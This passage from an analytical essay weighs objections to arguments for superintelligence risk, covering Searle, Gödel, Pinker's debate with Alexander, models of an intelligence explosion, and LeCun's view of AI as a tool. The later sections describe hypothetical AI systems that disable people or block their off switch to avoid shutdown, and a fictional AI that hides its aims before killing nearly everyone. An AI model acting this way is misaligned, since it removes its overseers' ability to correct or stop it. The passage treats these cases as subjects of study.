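Searle considered the objection that behaviour is all that matters. He agreed that it makes no difference whether a computer is conscious when it flies an aeroplane or wins at chess. But he argued that anyone who fears a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" must suppose that the malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness. This doesn't answer Bostrom, whose argument doesn't involve malice, as his pi-calculating machine shows. Bostrom says in a footnote that he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", the philosophical term for a mind's ability to have thoughts about things. The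 computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, also replies that the danger of AI is in its behaviour.

Searle argued that the computer Deep Blue did not literally play chess when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of playing. MIRI uses this example against him, since Kasparov lost whether or not Deep Blue was conscious. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, though nobody thinks the software wanted to cause the loss.

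Someone can agree with Searle about understanding and still expect machines to overtake people at many tasks. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle criticized in the same review, believes, for example, that digital systems can't think or know anything, but that ordinary artifacts outperform us in more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

Consciousness would matter to the argument if machines needed it to perform well. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out, since nobody knows what consciousness does for human planning. But this claim is about performance, and it would need its own evidence.

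### Gödel's theorem

An older objection does set a limit on performance. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved thirty years earlier about formal systems, which consist of fixed starting assumptions and fixed rules of proof. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system." A consistent system never proves a contradiction. If the system could prove the formula, it could also prove that the formula is provable, and it would contradict itself. The system therefore cannot prove the formula, so the formula is true.

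Lucas adds that any machine is a concrete version of some formal system, because it has a limited number of parts that work by definite rules. He concludes that no machine can be a complete model of the mind, because for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a truth that the machine can't produce but a human mind can see. Programmers can add the missing truth, but the improved machine will lack another one. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later similarly appealed to Gödel to argue that computation can't account for consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if the reasoning succeeds, computationalism is false.

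The weak point is the claim that a mind can see that the formula is true. The formula is true only if the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Lucas raises this problem himself and admits that people can only check whether a machine appears consistent. They can strictly prove only that the formula is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. The theorem also hardly applies to a system that sometimes contradicts itself, as chatbots and people both do.

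Even if Lucas is right, his argument doesn't refute step 2. He accepts that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he admits that the question it can't answer is trivial. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. A machine that could never prove one peculiar formula about itself might still be a better engineer or strategist than a human.

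### Skills that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, objected that people rely on intuition and a background of know-how they never put into words to cope with the world. He made this argument in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and then in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A cyclist can't write down how she keeps her balance. A guest who hears "It's cold in here" knows, without consulting a rule, that he might close the window. Much of this know-how comes from having a body and living among other people. The AI programs of the time consisted of explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and Dreyfus concluded that such rules could not capture human understanding.

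The best reply is to accept most of this and point out that engineers have largely stopped writing the rules. The makers of a neural network can't state what it has learned either, so in that respect it is closer to Dreyfus's picture of skill than to Schank's story programs. Some of Searle's critics proposed long ago to give the computer a body, with cameras to see and arms to handle things, so that it could learn about hamburgers as a child does. Language models have since picked up a great deal of everyday background knowledge from text alone. Dreyfus was right that common sense is hard to write down, but his argument applies only to AI built from handwritten rules.

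### Brains as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the most direct claim about performance, arguing that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. A second edition in 2025 kept the core argument.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Smith's colleague William Rapaport (2023) sets out Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. But the brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems that way. What such a system does next depends on much more than its last few states, and averaging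 over its behaviour discards information that matters. Turbulence in a fluid is one of the simplest examples. An approximate model won't help, they argue, because its errors grow exponentially. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible, and so is anything beyond it.

They admit that new mathematics could change this, but think it would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus. "We are not holding our breath," Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022).

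Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown, at most, that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems. To show that nobody ever could, they would need a proof. Alan Turing's work led to such a proof for the halting problem, showing that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith mention this result but have no equivalent for the brain, and they rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

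Rapaport also questions whether an AI needs to emulate a brain. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and an AI could similarly produce intelligent behaviour by steps unlike a brain's. It also doesn't need a perfect model of the world, since people drive cars and hold conversations without one. This second reply is stronger because it would hold even if the brain were impossible to model.

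### What machines have done since

The blogger Peter Hankins replied to Harris in *It's not Intelligence*, a 2016 post on Conscious Entities. He thought Harris had treated computation, inventiveness and agency as one thing. Computation, the moving around of numbers according to rules, is getting faster, but people who have used a word processor for 20 years still have to wait for it. Inventiveness depends partly on circumstances. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine in ancient times, but nobody then had the metallurgy to make strong boilers. Agency requires desires, plans and intentions, and Hankins thought machines had made no progress towards it. He argued that because machines can be fast and inventive without having agency, people could use such machines to match any machine that rebelled.

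In the comments, a reader objected that a machine only has to imitate agency to be dangerous. Hankins agreed that a machine could be a threat "without even pretending to intentionality", though he found mere imitation less frightening. He pointed out that ants imitate intentions very well, but an ants' nest would fare poorly against a human city.

Some of the critics' claims are specific enough to check. Hankins saw "few signs of any genuinely original thought" from AI in 2016, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even start to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. ChatGPT came out a few months after their book, and Rapaport remarks that it arguably does respond appropriately, whether or not it understands its responses.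 Landgrebe and Smith also expected machines to keep failing at puns, which chatbots now routinely explain.

Searle's supporters and opponents have both had to adjust. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as useless because a program that could converse so well was "science fiction". Such programs now exist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". This doesn't refute Searle, who never said that a machine could not do it, but it makes his example a more realistic picture of a system that performs well and may still lack understanding.

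This record doesn't prove that machines will eventually do everything people can. The machine in Lucas's argument still can't prove its own formula, and tests of existing systems can't rule out an undiscovered limit. But machines have passed most of the limits that the critics thought would matter in practice, and none of the critics has given a good reason to expect another limit below the human level.

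### Aims without understanding

The objection still raises a doubt about step 4, which supposes that machines may have aims. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Peter Levine defends Searle by arguing that computers don't want anything, so they are no more likely to rise up against us than tables and chairs are. He adds that a computer would not object if people rewrote its instructions to keep themselves in charge.

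A contributor to the forum discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* doubts that Searle has shown this. Searle compared human thought with a laptop's spell-checker, and the differences between them don't establish what every possible computer must lack. More importantly, step 4 does not require aims in Searle's sense, which only a conscious being could have. It requires only that a system choose actions by their expected results and, if something blocks one route, find another to the same result. Deep Blue did this within a game of chess. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off for the same reason that it protects its king, even if it felt nothing about being switched off.

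Some philosophers would call these real aims. Daniel Dennett held that crediting anything, even a person, with beliefs and desires is just a way of predicting what it will do. Fred Dretske was closer to Searle and denied that adding machines literally add, but he thought genuine beliefs come from the right kind of history, which can include learning. On that view, a machine that learned in the right way might have genuine beliefs. The danger doesn't depend on whether these aims count as real.

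The danger does depend on how steady a system's aims are. In 2024, ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English, but when asked about Searle's argument, it replied that it did not truly understand meaning. A system that changes its account of itself so easily might change its aims just as easily. Perhaps only a mind that understands what its aim is about can keep that aim in unfamiliar situations. If so, Searle's point would bear on the danger after all, but as a claim about performance. People can test that claim by changing a system's instructions or surroundings, putting obstacles in its way, and seeing whether it keeps working toward the same result.

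## The objection that intelligence is not one quantity that can keep rising

Other critics agree that thinking is information processing, but argue that this is a reason to find superintelligence less plausible. The best known is the psychologist Steven Pinker. His essay on Wiener's legacy, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, describes knowledge as patterns in matter or energy that correspond to states of the world, and reasoning as physical operations that transform those patterns. Purpose is a kind of feedback, in which a system acts to close the gap between the way things are and a goal. Pinker holds that brains work like this and that AI proves machines can too, so he fully accepts step 1. He rejects step 2 because he thinks it treats intelligence as a magic substance that machines will have more and more of.

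### A contraption of gadgets

In Pinker's view, intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge of how to pursue some goal in some domain. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. Computers have others, for simulating the climate or sorting millions of accounting records. Since the problems differ and so does the knowledge needed to solve them, Pinker calls it nonsensical to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence". (He also argues that a clever machine need not want power, which is a separate objection about goals.)

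In an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker defines intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy is intelligent if you want to win but stupid if you are trying to throw the game, and it may be smart under professional rules but stupid under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He accepts that IQ tests measure something, but compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves.

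The comparison with horsepower doesn't support the objection much, since engineers have raised the horsepower of cars enormously. Step 2 also doesn't require intelligence to be a single substance. A collection of gadgets could be superintelligent if enough of them were much better than ours, and there is no sign that individual gadgets stop improving at the human level. MIRI points out that within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

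Pinker's other claim, which is harder to answer, is that a real system has to learn about the world by observing it and testing explanations against it, and can do so only as fast as events unfold. He accuses the pessimists of confusing future AI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that calculates the whole future from the position and momentum of every particle. Reading the entire internet would not make a machine omniscient, because the internet is finite and there is always more to know.

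### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson replied that he had no definition of superintelligence but could give an example. He imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity days later. Joined by sped-up copies of von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, it would soon dominate the planet's intellectual life. If computationalism is true, an emulation of Einstein's brain could do this, and whether anyone can build one is an engineering question.

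Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, Einstein thought that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker argued that a machine that produced such advice in seconds would not be superintelligent. He added that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster hardly helps compared with knowing where to look. Aaronson objected that this changes the example, because his simulated Einstein knows where to look as well as the real one did and also thinks faster.

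Aaronson is right about the example, but Pinker also pointed out that particle accelerators and clinical trials would still run at their usual pace: "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." Suppose nine-tenths of the time needed for a discovery is spent thinking and one-tenth waiting for experiments. If the thinking took a thousandth as long, discoveries would come only about ten times faster, because the experiments would take as long as before. That would still fit a century of science into a decade. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so there would be hardly any waiting. Aaronson expected to know much more by 2030 about whether AI could produce original mathematical proofs, and AI now produces them.

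### The letters of autumn 2026

The argument resumed in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his arguments in the letter instead. One was that predictions of doom extrapolate intelligence from animals to dull humans, to smart humans and then to an omniscient machine, even though any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others.

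In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his case does not need such a strong claim about intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point these models will become more intelligent than people. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", such as just below the human level. He also denies that intelligence is only a name for unrelated skills, because abilities tend to rise together in people, animals and successive generations of AI.

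Much of Alexander's letter is about Pinker's record. In 2022, language models could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander notes that by the time of the letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

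Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker has not changed his mind about intelligence. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange, gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir" and takes off half a point for needing fifty pages to do so.

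Alexander was right and Pinker was wrong about whether the models would keep improving. Intelligence could still be a mechanism, since mechanisms can improve too, but that claim is now a weak objection to step 2. Unless Pinker can say which gadget machines will fail to acquire, describing intelligence in terms of gadgets gives no reason to expect a limit near the human level. Alexander's reply also has a gap, because progress could stop soon even if nobody knows where, and the reply doesn't address how fast progress will be. The philosopher Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that each of the usual claims about superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of its speed and scale.

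### Motorcycles, brain surgery and universal explainers

Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, criticized Bostrom's argument in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, published on his site Idle Words. He listed six premises. The first four resemble Harris's assumptions: matter can think, human minds are not the limit, and computers can still get much better. The last two are that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics and that it would want to improve itself.

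Cegłowski found the early premises easy to accept. A motorcycle is faster than a cheetah, and evolution could never have produced one directly. Engineers may similarly be able to build minds that evolution can't produce. He added that nobody knows how much smarter than people such minds could be, perhaps twice as smart or perhaps sixty thousand times.

Cegłowski was more suspicious of the later premises. For self-improvement to run at electronic speed, an artificial mind must be able to redesign itself and move into the new design without relearning everything at a human pace. He also argued that a surgeon can't find the part of his own brain that is good at surgery, operate on it, and repeat this until he is the best surgeon who ever lived. Everything in a brain connects to everything else, and an artificial mind may be just as tangled. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine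 could improve itself by editing its own parts. It is weaker against a machine that devises a better training method and trains a successor from scratch, as AI companies do now.

Cegłowski's talk opens with the physicists at Los Alamos, who worked out before the first atomic test whether the bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. There is no comparable theory of intelligence, which weakens confidence on both sides. Nobody can calculate whether runaway growth in intelligence will happen or how large the margin of safety is.

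In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He draws an analogy with computers. Once a machine has a fairly simple set of basic operations, it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human thought crossed a similar threshold. On his view, if we couldn't follow an AI's explanation, it could only be because we lacked speed or memory, which technology could provide. He concludes that no higher kind of mind exists, so a thinking machine would be a person like us, though perhaps a faster one.

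Even if Deutsch is right, his claim is about what people could eventually understand, while contests depend on what they can do in the time available. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every instruction in a chess program and play exactly as well as it does. But a program can examine a million positions in about a second, which would take a person nearly two years without sleep at one position a minute. Deutsch's universality would therefore rule out a mind that stands to us as we do to chickens, but not Aaronson's Einstein.

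### Effort divided by recalcitrance

The dispute about speed is easier to follow with an equation. Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, his word for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent by a given amount. If I is intelligence, O is effort (Bostrom calls it optimization power) and R is recalcitrance, then

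dI/dt = O/R.

Suppose that the machine does all the work of improving itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence. Suppose also that recalcitrance is proportional to I^p, where p describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. The equation becomes

dI/dt = I/I^p = I^(1−p),

if the units are chosen so that intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 unit a year.

If p = 0, each unit of improvement is as hard as the last, so a machine that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If p = 1, a machine twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort, but each improvement is twice as hard, so it gains the same amount every year. If p = 2, difficulty grows faster than effort, and dI/dt = 1/I. The square of intelligence then rises by 2 every year, so intelligence grows with the square root of time. If p is negative, improvements get easier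 as the machine gets smarter.

| p | Rate of growth | Intelligence after t years | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | I² | 1/(1 − t) | 0.9 years | 0.999 years |
| 0 | I | e^t | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + t | 9 years | 999 years |
| 2 | 1/I | √(1 + 2t) | 49.5 years | about 500,000 years |

The number of years depends on the starting rate, which is invented, but the differences between the rows do not. With p = −1, intelligence becomes infinite after exactly one year, so the formula must stop applying before then. In the other rows, the machine's intelligence never stops growing and eventually passes any given level. Rising recalcitrance is therefore more an objection to an intelligence explosion than to step 2, although growth that takes half a million years would not be a practical concern.

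Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) makes the objection in almost these terms. Benthall shows that Bostrom's rule gives exponential growth if recalcitrance is constant, but only linear growth in the long run if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. He thinks recalcitrance might well rise, because a system will make the easy improvements first.

Benthall then tries to show that improvement does get harder for prediction, which any intelligent system needs. An ideal predictor starts with some probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data come in. It can get better in four ways. It can calculate the revisions more accurately, until they are exact. It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start with better probabilities, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. Or it can get better data, which requires interacting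 with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting itself, and that people who worry about AI should think about who controls data and hardware.

He concedes that this is not decisive. It applies to a machine with fixed hardware and data, but AI companies keep adding more of both. Perfect calculation is also a very high limit, since nothing in Benthall's model implies that people are near it.

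### Are improvements getting harder?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often ends early. World population had been growing faster and faster when a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

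Thorstad expects AI research to slow down because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, compared with less than one in the 2000s. He doubts that better researchers would escape the problem, since the easy discoveries have already been made. Research also faces bottlenecks, as in the example of the experiments, and physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

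Thorstad then examines the evidence for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, citing Turing, who was not very different from an average person but designed the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of the field, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but didn't design computers.

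Bostrom went further than Chalmers and suggested a model in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, as in the row for p = −1. With constant outside help, the system in his model doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months and becomes infinitely intelligent at 18 months. His evidence was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If roughly constant effort produces each doubling, each unit of capacity takes less effort to add than the last. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. The research effort needed to sustain the doublings grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and he concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

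That conclusion doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition, which counts effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. Eighteen times the effort therefore added about three million times as many transistors a year, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. For transistors, p is about −0.8, not far from Bostrom's figure.

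Thorstad replies more convincingly that the number of transistors on a chip does not measure intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

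But whether improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every extra 100 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8, ignoring draws. A program that gains 100 points every year is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. The value of p also changes with the scale, so Bostrom's equation predicts nothing until someone defines a unit of intelligence. Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a quantity is a serious problem here for Bostrom's forecast, but also for Thorstad's measurements.

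### A workforce that grows

Recent models avoid the problem by measuring something else. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how they work. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. Twice the efficiency gives twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. An equation from the economist Charles Jones then describes how fast they make progress:

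dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth slows. But if the researchers are AI systems, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β). In the table's notation, p is β − λ.

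This model already includes Thorstad's point about good ideas, but that isn't enough to prevent an explosion. If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which then gets about 68% more done. The next improvement of the same percentage takes about 41% more work, so growth speeds up by about 19% with each doubling. If β is 1 instead, the next improvement takes twice as much work and growth slows down. Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, and nobody has measured either number well for frontier AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says good estimates are difficult to obtain. It also reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high level of intelligence.

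The model assumes that copies of an AI count as extra researchers. Forum readers debated this under *rebooting the singularity*, a post announcing that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author had replied to Thorstad and other sceptics. One reader objected that five copies of ChatGPT do not have ideas five times as good. The co-author replied that a company would gain more by duplicating a talented engineer, Ava, than by hiring the same number of strangers, who would be less talented on average. The co-author added that the copies could retrain and work on different problems. The reader agreed about the first few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". The disagreement is about λ, and settling it would take experiments with large teams of AI researchers.

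Bottlenecks matter in these models too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that only people can do some research tasks at first. The AI workforce may grow quickly, but in the long run research speeds up no faster than the set of human-only tasks shrinks. Even a large β would then be only one obstacle to an explosion.

Ord adds that intelligence can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between one AI system and its successor shrinks towards zero, a condition that is not obvious from the equations. If training a new system always takes three months, there can be at most four generations a year, however large the improvement each time, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord also points out that the mathematical models describe an explosion of efficiency, with more and more workers of the same ability, and that a real model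 of rising intelligence is still missing.

### If there is no explosion

Thorstad thinks that the argument for catastrophe needs more support without an intelligence explosion. If superintelligence arrives slowly, rival projects have time to catch up, so it is harder to see how one machine could take over the world. People also have time to learn and react. Less powerful machines may be unable to destroy humanity. If the machines are far off, safety research based on today's designs may be useless by the time it is needed.

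How much time people would have is a separate question. The abstract of the paper behind *rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak hypothesis about rapid progress from a strong one, and calls the weak one nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from an estimate for the whole American economy in which ideas become harder to find very quickly (β = 3.1), then lowers β somewhat to allow for duplicated work. It also assumes that AI research effort keeps growing fast for ten years after matching human effort. Under these assumptions, technology would become about 50 times more advanced in that decade, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace.

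People could also choose to go more slowly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates the effect of moving AI workers from making AI more capable to other jobs, such as safety research. On its central figures, where λ is about 1.4 times β, an explosion would become ordinary exponential growth if 47% of the AI workforce had other jobs by the time AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as capable.

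## The objection that AI remains a tool people can direct

Slowing AI down is justified only if very capable machines could escape human control, and some people who expect such machines doubt that they could. One is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He disputes step 4. LeCun and others who see AI as a tool argue that machines will have only the aims people give them, that people will find faults in time to fix them, and that AI systems can keep one another in check.

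### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out the argument about aims in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They describe intelligence as an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws. It helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so people now find it hard to imagine intelligence without a drive to dominate. But the urge to survive and dominate came from natural selection, which AI never went through. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with dominance. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They expect armies to use AI as a weapon, but they think the robots would remain under human command.

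Pinker makes the same argument in his essay on Wiener: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want power, while Bostrom infers that it need not want what is good for us. Both inferences are sound, but a machine's actual goals will depend on how people make it.

Pinker also rejects stories in which an AI causes disaster by following a careless instruction. In one, engineers tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. He objects that these stories assume engineers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume that the machine is brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to see what its makers meant. Pinker considers working out what a speaker intends to be part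 of intelligence. In his September 2026 letter to Alexander, he still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the machine that turns our bodies into paperclips.

The reply relies on Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals. A machine could understand that nobody wanted the town flooded, just as a swindler understands what his victims want, but whether it acts on that understanding depends on its goals. Pinker is right that a machine whose goal was to do what people mean would get better at it as it became more intelligent, and chatbots already handle loosely worded requests far better than older programs did. But engineers would have to give the machine that goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they can.

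The argument from evolution also assumes that AI will not start to evolve. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think "evolvable AI" might be dangerous long before it reaches human level. If programs copied themselves with small variations, the ones best at getting copied would spread, whether or not anyone had designed them to survive.

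### Fetching the coffee

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and Russell, Bengio and others replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Russell's main reply was a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Russell pointed out that the robot's best policy always includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

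If p is the chance that the person switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and delivering the coffee is worth 1, then leaving the person alone has an expected value of 1 − p. Pressing the button has an expected value of 1, so it is better even if p is one in a million.

LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics, but he thought nobody would build such a robot. Comparing it to a car, he asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Suppose the designers subtract a penalty c for harming anyone. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − c, so the robot presses it only if c is smaller than p, and a penalty of 1 rules it out. Zador objected that people would fight back. If pressing the button carries a risk r that they stop the robot, it is worth 1 − r, so the robot presses it only if r is smaller than p.

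Zador's protection weakens as machines improve, because r depends on how strong the robot is compared with the people. He answered that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. LeCun's penalty doesn't prevent this, because a force field harms no one. The designers would need another penalty for blocking the switch, and perhaps another for tricking the person into leaving the room. Another participant, Richard Mallah, thought there were too many such caveats to add one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

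LeCun also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on. That is reassuring for short errands, but not for a machine that runs a business for years. He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, because otherwise orangutans, which are clever but solitary, would try to dominate. But evolution gave every animal an instinct to survive, so animals can't show how an intelligent agent without that instinct would behave.

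LeCun's most important safeguard was that people must be able to change a machine's objective whenever bad effects appear. He thought this would be much easier than reforming people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. But a machine might resist the change, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Also, by his own account, engineers train existing AI systems in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then do their tasks without regard to it. If so, rewriting the objective changes nothing until engineers retrain the system, and retraining may be no more precise than the original training.

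In 2019, LeCun could add that nobody had a good design for a machine that invents new strategies to achieve an objective in the real world. He is now trying to build the main component of such a machine, the "world model" that he and Manyika discuss. It predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. A person can specify a target state, and the system searches for actions that lead to it. Russell's argument applies more directly to this kind of planner than to the systems LeCun was defending in 2019. In LeCun's favour, people would state the target openly and could add safeguards to it, which is harder to do with aims that a language model has picked up in training.

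In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, says both sides missed the real question, which is how probable it is that seeking power would be the best policy, or that a machine would learn to seek it. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that the idea is too unclear to have made meaningful predictions about real AI. This criticism doesn't fit the coffee robot example, where the behaviour follows strictly from the robot's definition, but it is fair when people treat that toy model as a forecast of what trained systems will do.

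### Fixing faults as they appear

Even if engineers get some aims wrong, they may have time to correct them. Pinker says people develop AI step by step, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it, as with any other technology. In the early 20th century, Western societies put up with very high numbers of accidental deaths in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers learned from the accident statistics, and the death rates have since fallen by more than 95%. LeCun makes the same point using early jetliners, which sometimes lost their wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts.

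An older article in Scientific American argued that AI's slow progress would leave time to build in checks at each stage. It quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who suggested that people would notice a takeover and turn the computers off. Progress has been much faster since then, but LeCun told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that he still expected it to be gradual, with no dramatic tipping point (Deepali, 2026, *LeCun at AI India Impact Summit*).

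In the 2019 exchange, LeCun, who then worked for Facebook, said that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He considered this unremarkable, since people correct bad side effects when they see them. Russell thought the case proved his point because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. Both men were right, because the company made a serious mistake and then changed course. It was able to change course because its software could not resist and the harm did not prevent its engineers from acting.

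Defenders doubt that both conditions would hold for a superintelligence. They expect people to get only one chance, and they think a machine with harmful aims would hide those aims. In the ending of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, the AI waits until its makers appear to have solved the problem of its aims. It then cures most diseases and ends poverty before killing nearly everyone. The story illustrates what defenders fear, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence that an AI would behave this way.

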